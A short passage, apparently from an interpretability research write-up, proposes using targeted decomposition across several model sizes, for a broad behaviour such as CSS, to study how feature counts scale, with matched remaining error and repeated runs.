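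Until that is practical, researchers could use targeted decomposition, which takes less compute, to study how counts grow with model size. They could decompose models of several sizes for the same broad behaviour, such as CSS, whose inputs are varied enough that a ceiling like the one for the two prompts wouldn't matter. They would need to match the remaining error across sizes and repeat each run with more capacity and other seeds.
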